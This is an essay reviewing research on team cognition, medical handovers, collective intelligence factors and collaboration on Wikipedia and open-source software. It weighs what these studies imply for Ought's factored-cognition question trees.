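Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. They found a correlation of 0.38 between performance and team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and the divided knowledge of transactive memory. The correlation was 0.44 when people judged the team's performance and 0.31 when researchers used an objective measure, such as a score in a simulation. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus corrected all these figures for unreliable measurement, which made them higher than the raw correlations.

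They also tested whether team cognition helps predict performance beyond other features of a team. Members' attachment to the group and the quality of their teamwork together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

Divided knowledge appeared to matter more than shared knowledge:

| What researchers measured | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
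|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge, overall | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of members' models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of members' models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Divided knowledge, overall | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Specialisation only | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| General transactive memory scales | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Much of this difference may come from the questionnaires, so it may be weaker evidence for dividing thought than it looks. The general scales also include questions about how smoothly the team coordinates, which is close to asking how well it works. When researchers measured only how much members specialised, the correlation with performance was 0.35, almost the same as for accurate models.

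DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also expected divided knowledge to matter most in decision-making teams, which combine information rather than physical actions. A question tree is more like these teams than like a flight crew. But in these teams, shared knowledge had a correlation of 0.40 with performance, and divided knowledge had a correlation of 0.30. The estimates were too imprecise to show that shared knowledge matters more, but they don't support the idea that such teams can do without it.

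None of the teams in the meta-analysis did work with low interdependence, the kind of work that proponents of factored cognition hope to turn hard problems into. The meta-analysis therefore shows that knowledge of the task and of colleagues is associated with success when jobs depend on each other, but it doesn't show whether people need that knowledge once somebody has divided the work well.

### The same picture or compatible ones

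In Endsley's view, team members need the same understanding of a situation only where their jobs overlap. During an operation, for example, the surgeon and the anaesthetist both need to know how much blood the patient has lost. The anaesthetist also needs to know the exact dose of each drug, and the surgeon which vessels are still open, but neither needs the other's details.

In 2006 the British ergonomist Neville Stanton and his colleagues argued instead that people with different jobs understand even the facts they share differently. When a patient loses blood, the surgeon thinks about closing a vessel and the anaesthetist about replacing fluid. In their view, these understandings need only be compatible enough for each person to work without hindering the other. Like Hutchins, Stanton treats people and instruments as one system, and he attributes awareness to the system as a whole. Endsley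 objects that a display can hold information but can't be aware of anything.

Some of the evidence for Endsley's view comes from simulations that are paused to ask participants about the situation. Participants who answer correctly also tend to perform better. Endsley and Cheryl Bolstad also tested how much information teammates should see. Under a heavy workload, teams did better when they saw selected information from a teammate's job than when they saw a full copy of the teammate's screens. This supports sharing the information that teammates need in common, and suggests that extra information can hurt performance.

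Stanton's group relied more on records of what people said and did. In Royal Navy exercises, they drew networks of the information that a frigate's crew used, and found that different members used different parts of it at different times. This shows that crew members can work together with different pictures of the situation, but not that the differences improve their work. In a later experiment, Linda Sorensen and Stanton compared teams in several communication networks, including those Leavitt had used. Teams in which the necessary information was better distributed also did better, and the Y network did best.

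These results don't settle the dispute, because both sides expect a team to do well when each member has the information their job requires. To test which side is right, an experimenter would have to give some teams identical descriptions of the facts they share, and other teams descriptions written for each job. Stanton's view is more convenient for factored cognition, because a helper could work from a short description written only for them. But someone must know the helper's job well enough to write that description, and the helper can't easily tell if it leaves out something important.

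### Taking over someone else's patient

A doctor starting a night shift may take over dozens of patients whom other doctors have treated all day. In a handover, the departing doctor has a few minutes to explain each case. A handover resembles a question tree more closely than a cockpit does, because one person leaves and another has to continue from the information left behind.

In 1994, Laura Petersen and colleagues studied the risks of doctors covering for other teams at a Boston hospital. Among patients who suffered a preventable injury from medical care, 26% were under the care of a doctor from another team at the time, compared with 12% of similar patients who came to no harm. The hospital later introduced a computer program that gave covering doctors a standard summary of each patient. The extra risk was then no longer statistically detectable, although the estimate was too imprecise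 to show that it had gone.

Departing doctors are poor judges of how well they have explained a case. In a 2010 study by Vivian Chang and colleagues, junior doctors at a children's hospital named the most important thing they had told their replacement about each patient. The replacement did not mention it 60% of the time, even though the departing doctor believed the message had got through. Both doctors knew the work and could talk freely, but their shared medical knowledge did not ensure that they understood the patient in the same way.

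### A structured summary

In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a handover programme called I-PASS. They introduced it in the children's departments of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, and compared six months before it with six months after. The name stands for five things that a handover should cover. For a child with asthma, they might be:

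- Illness severity: she is stable now but could get worse.
- Patient summary: she is six, arrived this morning struggling to breathe, and has improved with treatment.
- Action list: check her oxygen level at ten o'clock.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: if she needs her inhaler more than every two hours, call intensive care.
- Synthesis by receiver: the new doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

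Only the action list looks like a sub-question in a tree. A worker given only this list could check the oxygen level and report it correctly, but she wouldn't know what result to worry about or what to do about it. The synthesis addresses the problem Chang and her colleagues found by letting the departing doctor hear what the arriving doctor has understood. To do the same in a strict question tree, a worker would have to send back her understanding of the question for approval before she started.

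Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors. Doctors classified what they found without knowing whether each case came from before or after the change. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change, so the improvement did not come from longer ones.

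The study had no comparison hospitals that carried on as before, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes during the same period. However, adverse events that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier or that the nurses had become less thorough. A more serious problem is that the hospitals changed many things at once. Doctors also attended workshops, practised handovers and received feedback from senior colleagues, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the five headings. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

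Starmer and colleagues later introduced the programme at 32 hospitals, in other specialties as well as children's medicine. In 2023, they reported that adverse events related to handovers had fallen by 47%. But doctors reported these events themselves, and those who had just completed the training may have expected an improvement. In a randomised trial published in 2018, Brian Parent and colleagues introduced a version of I-PASS to eight intensive care units at different times, in random order. Doctors less often felt unprepared because of a poor handover, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner. The trial is good evidence that structured handovers help the next doctor, but weaker evidence about how much they help patients.

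### How little context is enough

Two and a half minutes of talk gives the new doctor very little context, which is encouraging for Ought. But the doctor also has the patient's records, can examine the child and ask the nurses, and has treated asthma before. I-PASS shows that a short summary can be enough for someone who already has a good mental model and can find out more. The studies didn't test whether it is enough for someone who knows little about medicine or can see only the summary.

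The risk also grows with the number of handovers. In a simulation that British doctors published in 2007, information about 12 imaginary patients went through five successive handovers. When people only talked, 2.5% of the information survived. When they also took notes, 85.5% survived, and with a printed sheet 99% did. A tree of workers who each stay for 15 minutes could need 96 handovers to cover a day. At the simulation's rates of loss, about 5% of the information would be left with note-taking and 82% with the printed sheet. Workers should therefore pass on the original record as well as their own account of it, especially if they change as often as the programmers in a later experiment, who handed over code every ten minutes.

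The printed sheet preserves only the facts that somebody chose to write down, so it doesn't help the next doctor if nobody realised that a slight rise in temperature was important. In a hospital, the person who writes the summary has usually followed the patient for a whole shift and can say which changes are worrying. One of Ought's workers would have seen hardly any changes after 15 minutes, and would have to rely on her predecessors' notes to tell which ones mattered.

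## Tests that measure the general ability of a group

Studies of handovers measure how well doctors do one job, and a team that hands over patients well may be poor at planning a budget. In 2010, researchers led by Anita Woolley, who studies organisations, concluded that some groups are better than others at thinking tasks in general, and that this has surprisingly little to do with how intelligent their members are. If they are right, a group's way of working may partly make up for its members' limits, which is what Ought hopes to achieve with a question tree.

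### One score for many tasks

Woolley and her colleagues borrowed their method from research on individual intelligence. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. This didn't have to be true, since someone who spends all her time on arithmetic might neglect her vocabulary.

Psychologists summarise such patterns with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many tests. In a varied set of mental tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the differences in people's scores, and the others account for much less. Psychologists call this first factor general intelligence, or *g*.

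A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for everything two tests have in common, the correlation between the tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, if vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic 0.7, their correlation should be 0.56. When the products match the actual correlations for every pair of tests, one factor is an adequate summary. But this doesn't show what the factor is. Poor sleep could also produce a single factor, if some people slept badly before the tests and did worse on all of them.

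### Forty groups, five tasks and a game of checkers

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in two studies, reported in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. In one, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. Finally, they played checkers against a computer.

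Groups that did well on one task tended to do somewhat better on the others, with an average correlation between tasks of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the differences in scores and the next for 18%. Woolley and colleagues called the first the collective intelligence factor, or *c*. It fitted the scores closely. For example, *g versus c*, a review of this research by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), lists loadings of 0.73 for the visual puzzles and 0.69 for typing. Multiplying them gives the correlation that the factor predicts between the two tasks, 0.50, which was also the actual correlation.

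The figure of 43% sounds more impressive than it is. If there are k tasks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first factor's share is:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives 42%. But five completely unrelated tasks would still give 20%.

More impressively, *c* predicted how well groups played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence. The other study used 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks. The first factor accounted for 44% of the differences, but its correlation with performance on the final task, designing and building a model house under strict rules, was only 0.28.

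Woolley and colleagues then looked for features of groups that went with a high *c*. Motivation, satisfaction and attachment to the group did not. These are the correlations they found for some other features:

| | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average social perceptiveness | 0.26 |
| Unevenness in how often members spoke | −0.41 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
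| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |

*Speaking out of turn* describes the test of social perceptiveness, in which participants look at 36 photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Women scored higher than men, which seemed to explain most of the advantage of groups with more women. Woolley and colleagues recorded speaking turns in only some groups, using badges. When they analysed perceptiveness, speaking turns and the proportion of women together, only perceptiveness was statistically significant, and only just. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that many people score near the maximum on the test, so it may also be a poor measure.

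The low correlations with intelligence are weaker evidence than they seem. With 40 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the first study could easily have missed a real effect. Randomly formed groups also differ less in average ability than individuals do. If IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7. Woolley and colleagues found that intelligence predicted success on the building task with a correlation of 0.33 for 63 people working alone and 0.18 for groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

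### Groups that communicated by text

In *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017), Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe an experiment they published in 2016. They put 324 people into 86 groups that could communicate only by text chat. The groups thought of ways to attract tourists, chose which applicants a college should admit, planned a shopping trip and tried to maximise the profits of a sweet factory.

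Barlow and Dennis found an average correlation of −0.05 between groups' scores on different tasks, and no combination of three or more tasks produced a single factor. When 91 people did the same tasks alone, a factor did appear, and it correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. Barlow and Dennis concluded that *c* measures how well people work together face to face, rather than a general ability of groups.

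The results also show why the first factor's share of the variance can mislead. Rowe and colleagues report that it was 42% in Barlow and Dennis's groups, almost the same as in Woolley's. But they list only three tasks for Barlow and Dennis's study, and with three tasks the first factor always accounts for at least 33%, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

Text chat is probably not the whole explanation, because Woolley's team had already found a factor in groups that used it. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the test with photographs of eyes predicted *c* as well for groups working online as for groups in the same room. The online groups couldn't see each other's faces, so the test may partly measure how well people work out what others mean. A worker in a question tree also needs this skill when she reads a question from a stranger.

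Rowe and colleagues blame Barlow and Dennis's choice of tasks, because there was little evidence that the tasks were reliable. However, the same tasks did produce a factor when people worked alone. The tasks may require different things from a group. A group can brainstorm well if its members just add ideas to a list, but they have to agree on which applicant to choose.

### Other ways to produce a factor

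Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined data from six earlier samples and argued that *c* explains little of the differences between groups on many tasks. In Woolley's first study, for example, *c* explains 53% of the differences on the visual puzzles, but only 13% on the moral judgements and 10% on brainstorming. These shares are the squares of each task's loading on *c*.

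However, some ordinary intelligence tests would also fail by this standard. Across eight samples, *c* explained an average of 30% of the differences on each task. Rowe and colleagues give the same figure for *g* in an intelligence test that 85 people took individually.

Credé and Howardson also suggested that some groups may not have tried very hard. Suppose scores on five tasks are uncorrelated among groups that do try, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. The correlation between any two tasks across all the groups would then be about 0.26. This is close to the 0.28 that Woolley and colleagues found, but it would result from differences in effort rather than intelligence.

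Credé and Howardson were also concerned that a group's scores depend on its members. If one member is good at both typing and puzzles, her group will do well on both, and scores on the two tasks will be correlated even if working together adds nothing. Their simulations showed that differences between individuals could account for most of the correlation between tasks.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data don't support either explanation. The original study also gives some reason to doubt that effort was responsible, because groups' motivation did not predict *c*. But people who are barely trying may not admit it, and a correlation between group scores alone can't distinguish good teamwork from good members.

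### Smart groups of smart people

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, found a general factor in group scores, but they thought it mostly reflected the members' intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. They found no support for the idea that groups do better because they include more women or take turns more evenly.

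In Woolley's studies, the average correlation between members' intelligence and *c* was 0.15, which means that intelligence accounted for about 2% of the differences in *c* between groups. Differences in the tasks probably explain some of the gap between 2% and 80%. Bates and Gupta's groups did tasks much like those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing visual patterns. If one member knows the missing letters, she can tell the others. Intelligence may help less when a group types a text together, because the members also have to avoid copying the same paragraph twice.

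We can't tell from this which estimate is closer to the truth for groups in general, because neither set of tasks was a random sample of what groups do. The estimates also differ between research teams. Rowe and colleagues found an average correlation between members' IQ and *c* of 0.10 in studies by Woolley and her collaborators, and 0.32 in studies by others.

### Pooling the studies

Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers who had not worked with Woolley. Her team reproduced the factor in every attempt, but the independent attempts all failed at least in part. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the correlations being tested. Researchers need about 84 groups for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and most studies had fewer.

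The review did find that 163 of 171 correlations between pairs of tasks were positive, although most were below 0.3. Across eight samples with 857 groups, *c* had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a later task, such as a class presentation or a video game. In the five samples that also measured members' average IQ, IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with later performance. But all except one of the samples used to test *c* came from Woolley and her collaborators. Three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of work, had found a correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, so *c* may predict a group's performance only about as well as an ordinary intelligence test does.

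Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor that predicted performance on other tasks. How the members collaborated was the best predictor of *c*, followed by their individual skill and then by the make-up of the group. However, a group may collaborate smoothly because its members find the tasks easy. The larger sample answers the complaint that the earlier studies were too small, but the concern about independence remains because Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone also worked on this study.

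Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from the same number of studies and groups and concluded that *c* has three parts, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. This makes the original claim less sweeping, since a group could be better at remembering than at reasoning. The three-part model fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together, which Ought's workers would never have.

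The evidence supports a modest version of the original claim. Groups that do well on one short task tend to do slightly better on others, at least if the tasks resemble those in Woolley's tests. The claim that this has little to do with members' intelligence is much less certain. Most of the groups had two to six members and worked for an hour or two on tasks that researchers chose. Few of the tasks required anyone to build on a long chain of earlier work, which a large question tree would require.

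### Free conversation and isolated workers

These tests bear only indirectly on factored cognition, because the members of each group could see the whole task and talk about it freely. The scores can show which groups used this freedom best, but not how they would have done without it. A high *c* may therefore be a sign of good conversation, and people who converse well might lose the most if they had to work apart.

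If Bates and Gupta are right that ability matters most, their result is partly discouraging for Ought. A question tree is supposed to solve problems that are too hard for any of its workers, and a group whose score mostly reflects its members' intelligence shows no sign of doing that. However, the 80% figure describes differences between groups that all worked in much the same way. In Ought's thought experiment, every worker has the same ability, so one tree can outperform another only by dividing and combining the work differently. Bates and Gupta's result can't show how large the resulting difference might be.

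Able people might lose little by not talking to each other. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michal Kosinski and others gave people with an average IQ of 122 an intelligence test to take alone. Each question was a visual puzzle with eight possible answers. When the researchers put the participants into imaginary groups of 12 and took the most common answer to each puzzle, the groups scored as high as a person with an IQ of 145. This works when mistakes are spread over the seven wrong answers, so that the right answer is more popular than any one of them.

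A question tree could use the same method by giving one question to 12 isolated workers. But each of Kosinski's participants saw the whole puzzle, a grid of patterns with one piece missing. Someone who saw only one square of the grid would have no pattern to complete, and asking 11 more people about the same square wouldn't help.

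## The records of Wikipedia and open-source software

Most of the groups in Woolley's studies worked together for an afternoon or less. But the volunteers who write Wikipedia and open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, copy and change) build on each other's work for years. Most of them never meet, and many contribute only a small correction. Records of their work should therefore show whether strangers can make something large out of small contributions.

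### What the archives contain

Wikipedia keeps almost every version of every article. Most programmers use software that does the same for code, recording each saved change, or commit, with its author and date. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of groups through years of work that the members care about, which they cannot do in a laboratory.

But the volunteers weren't randomly assigned to their projects. *Assessing the value of cooperation in Wikipedia* found a strong correlation between the number of edits to an article and its quality. It also describes a process in which edits lead to more edits, with popular topics receiving the most. A famous subject may have a good article because it has good sources, so the correlation doesn't show that a neglected article would improve if a hundred people started editing it.

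The archives also contain a lot of material that isn't teamwork. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, started with a database of more than 125 million projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They removed projects with only one developer, very short or inactive projects, copies, and projects that weren't software, such as a "clock" that saved a commit every second. Only 1.4% of the projects were left.

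Gote and colleagues sampled only projects that were still active in 2020. This is a sensible way to study living projects, but it leaves out any that fell apart because their members couldn't coordinate. Suppose 80 of 100 large projects collapse from poor coordination and 20 do well. Someone who studies only those 20 will conclude that large groups coordinate well.

Even the choice of software for reading the archives can affect a study's results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three published studies with four tools. The main conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the third study's results differed enough between tools to change its conclusion.

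### Many editors and a few main authors

In 2008, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut studied when extra editors help a Wikipedia article. They examined how the quality ratings that Wikipedia's volunteers give to articles changed as people worked on the articles. They also measured two kinds of coordination. Editors can plan and argue on an article's separate talk page, or a few people can write most of the article, which gives it a structure that others can follow without discussion.

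Wikipedia articles with more editors tended to be better only when the editors coordinated suitably, and worse when they didn't. Having a small core do most of the work was especially useful when there were many editors. Discussion was also associated with improvement, but it didn't become more useful as the number of editors grew. Both kinds of coordination helped most while an article was still taking shape.

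Suppose two articles have 50 editors each. Three people write nearly all of the first while the other 47 correct dates and spelling, but each of the 50 writes a paragraph of the second. The second article will probably repeat itself, and somebody will have to put the paragraphs in order. However, Kittur and Kraut's results don't prove that concentrating the work causes the improvement. A devoted expert might both improve an article and do most of the editing. If so, leaving an article to three people wouldn't help much unless one of them was an expert.

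The effect of adding editors also depends on the kind of work. Kittur, Lee and Kraut proposed in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that extra editors help with tasks that need little coordination and do harm when tasks depend heavily on each other. Article ratings and reviewers' comments supported this. For example, an editor can correct a date without reading the rest of the article, but has to know what every section contains to reorganise it.

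Wikipedia as a whole also relied on a small group at first. Administrators, volunteers with extra powers to settle disputes and block vandals, made around half of all edits in 2003 and 2004, according to a research group's blog post, *Long Tail of user participation in Wikipedia* (Chi, 2007). Their share later fell as many more people joined.

As more people joined Wikipedia, organising took up a larger share of the work. Kittur, Suh and colleagues (2007), in *He Says, She Says*, measured work other than writing articles, such as discussing them, resolving conflicts and drafting rules. More than 90% of edits in 2001 were to articles, but by the middle of 2006 the share had fallen to about 70%. The number of other edits for each article edit therefore rose almost fourfold.

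Some of this must be process loss, since arguing about rules takes time away from working on articles. But a written rule can also spare thousands of later editors the same argument. *Talk before you type* (2007) found that people used talk pages especially to plan edits and enforce Wikipedia's guidelines, and that Wikipedia remained good at repairing vandalism despite its rapid growth. Workers in a question tree could follow written rules like these, but they would have no talk page for working out new ones.

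Wikipedia may be unusual because it is so large. In *Beyond Wikipedia*, Kittur and Kraut (2010) studied more than 6,000 smaller wikis on other subjects and found that the methods that best kept editors from fighting didn't always improve the text. Isolated workers arranged in a tree wouldn't fight, but they could still produce contradictory text.

### Hiding decisions from other programmers

Programmers have thought more explicitly than encyclopedia writers about how to divide work. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that indexes titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end until every word has been first, then sorts all the resulting lines alphabetically. For example, "Why whales sing" also appears as "whales sing Why" and "sing Why whales", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

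The obvious way to divide the program is by its steps. One programmer writes the part that reads the titles, another the part that moves the words, and another the part that sorts the lines. But all three programmers have to know how the computer stores the titles in its memory. If the list becomes too long and they have to store it differently, every part must change.

Parnas preferred to have one part store the lines, with its method hidden from the other parts. They can get the second word of line 40 from it, but they don't depend on how it finds the word. If the method changes, only that part has to change. His rule was to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each part, or module, to hide one of them from the others. The result is modularity, a design in which parts depend on each other only through a few agreed interfaces.

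In Ought's example, the worker split 351 × 5019 by steps, which works for multiplication because only numbers pass between the steps. On a harder problem, she would have to foresee which decisions might change. That probably takes experience with similar problems, and she has only 15 minutes to work on this one.

Parnas's rule is nevertheless some of the best support for context-limited work, because it suggests that people can do better when they know less about each other's pieces. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, at first disagreed. His project had given every programmer documentation of the whole system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he warned that Parnas's approach depended on perfectly defined interfaces, and argued that openness helps expose mistakes in them. Twenty years later, he wrote that Parnas had been right. This is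 one experienced manager's opinion rather than an experiment, and it concerns the inner workings of modules. Brooks didn't suggest that programmers shouldn't know what the program is for.

### The number of links

Brooks is better known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn about the project from people who are already behind, somebody has to divide the work again, and there are more people to keep informed. If everyone in a group of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is:

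n(n − 1)/2

A group of five people has 10 possible pairs, and a group of fifty has 1,225. If each pair talks for half an hour a week, each member spends two hours a week talking in the smaller group and 24.5 hours in the larger one.

People can organise themselves to avoid most of these links. Ten teams of five, whose leaders talk to each other, have 145 links, with ten inside each team and 45 among the leaders. A question tree with 50 workers has only 49. By Brooks's arithmetic, the tree is therefore better, provided that the work doesn't require the missing links. But every worker in the tree is a newcomer who needs time to learn about the task. If each spends five of their 15 minutes reading what they need to know, each loses a third of their working time.

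Brooks also recommended a "surgical team", in which one or two highly skilled people write the important code and everyone else supports them. This structure closely resembles that of the Wikipedia articles with many editors and a small core.

### Whether code resembles the organisation that wrote it

In 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their communication patterns, an idea that became known as Conway's law. One of his examples was a research company that had eight people write two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Five people wrote the first compiler, which ran in five phases, and three wrote the second, which ran in three.

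Conway reasoned that two parts can work together only if their designers agree on how, and that they have to communicate to agree. Workers in different branches of a question tree can't communicate with each other, so the worker above them would have to notice from their reports if the parts don't fit together.

In 2006, Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared two programs from very different organisations. Volunteers in many places had developed the Linux operating system together, while the company Netscape had developed the Mozilla web browser commercially before releasing its code in 1998. The researchers recorded which files in each program used which others, and calculated the average share of the program that a change to one file could affect, directly or indirectly.

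For example, if file A uses file B and B uses file C, a change to C could affect all three files, a change to B could affect A and B, and a change to A could affect only A. The average is two files out of three, or 67%. The average was about 17% for the first public version of Mozilla and about 5% for a version of Linux of similar size. The Linux developers could therefore change a file with less risk of breaking someone else's work.

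This fits Conway's law, but an operating system and a browser do different jobs, which may call for different designs. The researchers later compared several pairs of programs that did similar jobs. In every pair, the one from the looser organisation was more modular. It is still unclear whether loose organisation made the programs modular, since scattered volunteers may only be able to work on programs that are already modular.

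Mozilla's developers redesigned it later in 1998, and the average fell to about 3%, lower than for Linux. People other than scattered volunteers can therefore produce a modular design too. Like Growney's vice-president with her report, the developers reorganised the whole so that other people could work on the parts, which required them to understand how the existing parts depended on each other.

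In a 2016 review of 142 studies, Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin examined how often the links between people match the links between the things they make. The match was common but not universal, both within companies and between them. They concluded that people in industries where technology changes quickly probably do better if they know about more than the parts they make. This counts against giving each worker only the knowledge her own piece seems to require.

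Open collaborative projects, most of which made software, didn't fit the pattern. People often worked on closely connected code without belonging to the same organisation or talking directly. A question tree would also require people to work this way, but the volunteers had less need to ask each other questions because they could read the code they depended on, see recent changes to it, and test whether their own changes worked.

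### The dispute over output per person

If people mostly coordinate through the code, adding developers might cost less than Brooks thought. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that it could even raise the output of each person. In a typical project, output R grew with the number of active developers c as:

R ∝ c^(4/3)

When the number of active developers doubles, output rises by a factor of about 2.5, so each person produces about 26% more.

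Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer soon found the opposite in 58 large projects, measuring output by the number of characters people changed. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that average output per team member was proportional to team size raised to the power −0.86. A team twice as large therefore produces about 45% less per member and only 10% more in total.

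Maillart and Sornette argued that the results conflict less than they seem to, because their own effect weakens and tends to disappear above 30 to 50 active developers. Scholtes and his colleagues had chosen only projects with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each team's method to both teams' projects. The table gives the share of projects in which output per person rose with the number of people:

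| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 99% | 95% |
| Sornette's, adjusted | 91% | 72% |
| Scholtes's | 18% | 0% |
| Scholtes's, adjusted | 43% | 19% |

The choice of method evidently mattered more than the choice of projects. Each adjustment removes a problem that Gut and Goldman found in one of the methods. Sornette's team seems to have averaged only the statistically significant results, which excluded many periods when output barely changed with the number of people. Scholtes's team included the first days of each project, when a developer may upload years of earlier work at once, making a tiny team look far more productive than the larger team that follows. The adjusted version leaves out the first 330 days.

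Much of the remaining gap may come from how each team measured size. Sornette's team counted people who were active within the same five days, while Scholtes's counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. Suppose a project has the same ten developers all year. In a quiet week, two of them make one change each. Just before a release, eight of them make three changes each. On Sornette's measure, the number of people has risen fourfold and output twelvefold, so each person seems to produce more in a larger group. On Scholtes's measure, the team hasn't grown, and the increase might only show that people are busy at the same time.

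Sornette and his colleagues proposed two explanations. One developer's changes might prompt others to make more, or larger groups might be more likely to include one of the few people who do most of the work. Suppose one developer in 20 makes 100 changes a week and everyone else makes one. About 77% of groups of five have no prolific developer, so their members average one change each. A typical group of 40 has two, which raises its average to about six. As with Marjorie Shaw's puzzle groups, the larger group can do better even if nobody benefits from working together.

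Scholtes and his colleagues favoured the explanation that people in large teams have to coordinate more. Output per person fell most in projects where developers increasingly had to build on changes by others. They checked that the decline wasn't due only to people who made a single commit and left. Gote and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, later studied 201 projects chosen to cover the full range of team sizes, and again found that people in larger teams produced less. According to Gut and Goldman, that study found a slight advantage to growth for teams of fewer than 20, and lower productivity where people more often edited other people's code.

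Gut and Goldman also describe a study by Goran Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. The researchers measured how evenly people shared the work by calculating an effective team size, which equals the number of members if everyone does the same amount. If one of five people does 80% of the work and the others do 5% each, the effective size is only about 2.2. Productivity was higher when a few people did most of the work and the rest helped occasionally. In data from companies, however, Luigi Lavazza and colleagues mostly found no reliable effect of scale.

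On balance, the evidence suggests that growth makes large projects less efficient, while its effect on small ones is uncertain. It provides little information about whether larger teams can write programs that smaller ones can't, which is closer to Ought's question. The number of characters changed doesn't measure how hard the problems were, and replacing 1,000 clumsy lines with ten good ones may be especially useful work. Newer records will be harder to interpret because bots and AI agents, some of which now rewrite large programs, also make commits.

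### Working alone, one layer at a time

People in an open-source project may not work together very much, according to James Howison and Kevin Crowston's *Collaboration Through Open Superposition* (2014). Howison had taken part in BibDesk, a program for managing references, and he and Crowston checked what he had observed there against the archives of two messaging programs, Fire and Gaim. The overwhelming majority of tasks had only one programmer. When a task looked too big for one person, the developers were more likely to put it off until it became easier than to form a team and divide it.

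An invented example shows how waiting can make a task easier. Users of a reference program want to sort their papers into folders, but adding this feature would take one volunteer several months, so nobody does it. A year later, someone who wants to mark the papers she has read adds a way to label them. Another volunteer then realises that a folder can be a list of papers with the same label and adds folders in a weekend, completing a job that nobody had planned to divide.

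Howison and Crowston call each of these contributions a layer. Each layer improves a program that already works, so the person who adds it gets something useful even if nobody adds another. This helps explain how volunteers can build a complicated program without a plan or a manager. They can discover a good division of the work by doing it, as the sailors who lost their gyrocompass did.

A question tree resembles this in that each worker completes her piece alone. But she can't put off a hard question in the hope that somebody will add a useful layer for other reasons. She has to divide it now, and an answer to one part may be worthless if the other parts fail. The finding also raises a doubt about dividing hard tasks deliberately, because these developers were free to split a large task among themselves and usually preferred to wait. They may have been right that splitting it would be too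 difficult, or they may just have disliked organising other volunteers, who could refuse. Workers in a tree can't refuse, so if that was the reason, the finding would hardly matter for Ought.

### People who choose their own pieces

According to Maillart and Sornette, the two main rules of open-source projects are that people choose their own tasks and that others review the results. Someone who volunteers to fix a fault has often run into it herself, so she knows what the program should have done. She can search the rest of the code for the cause, read old discussions, and run the program to test her change. If she stays for years, she also learns which parts are fragile and who understands them.

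In 2002, Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb studied the web server Apache, which had code from nearly 400 people. The 15 most active developers had made more than 80% of the changes, but only about two-thirds of the repairs to reported faults. Occasional contributors therefore helped relatively more with fixing faults than with building new parts. Fixing a fault is usually a fairly small task with a clear test of success, and somebody else has already worked out the program's structure.

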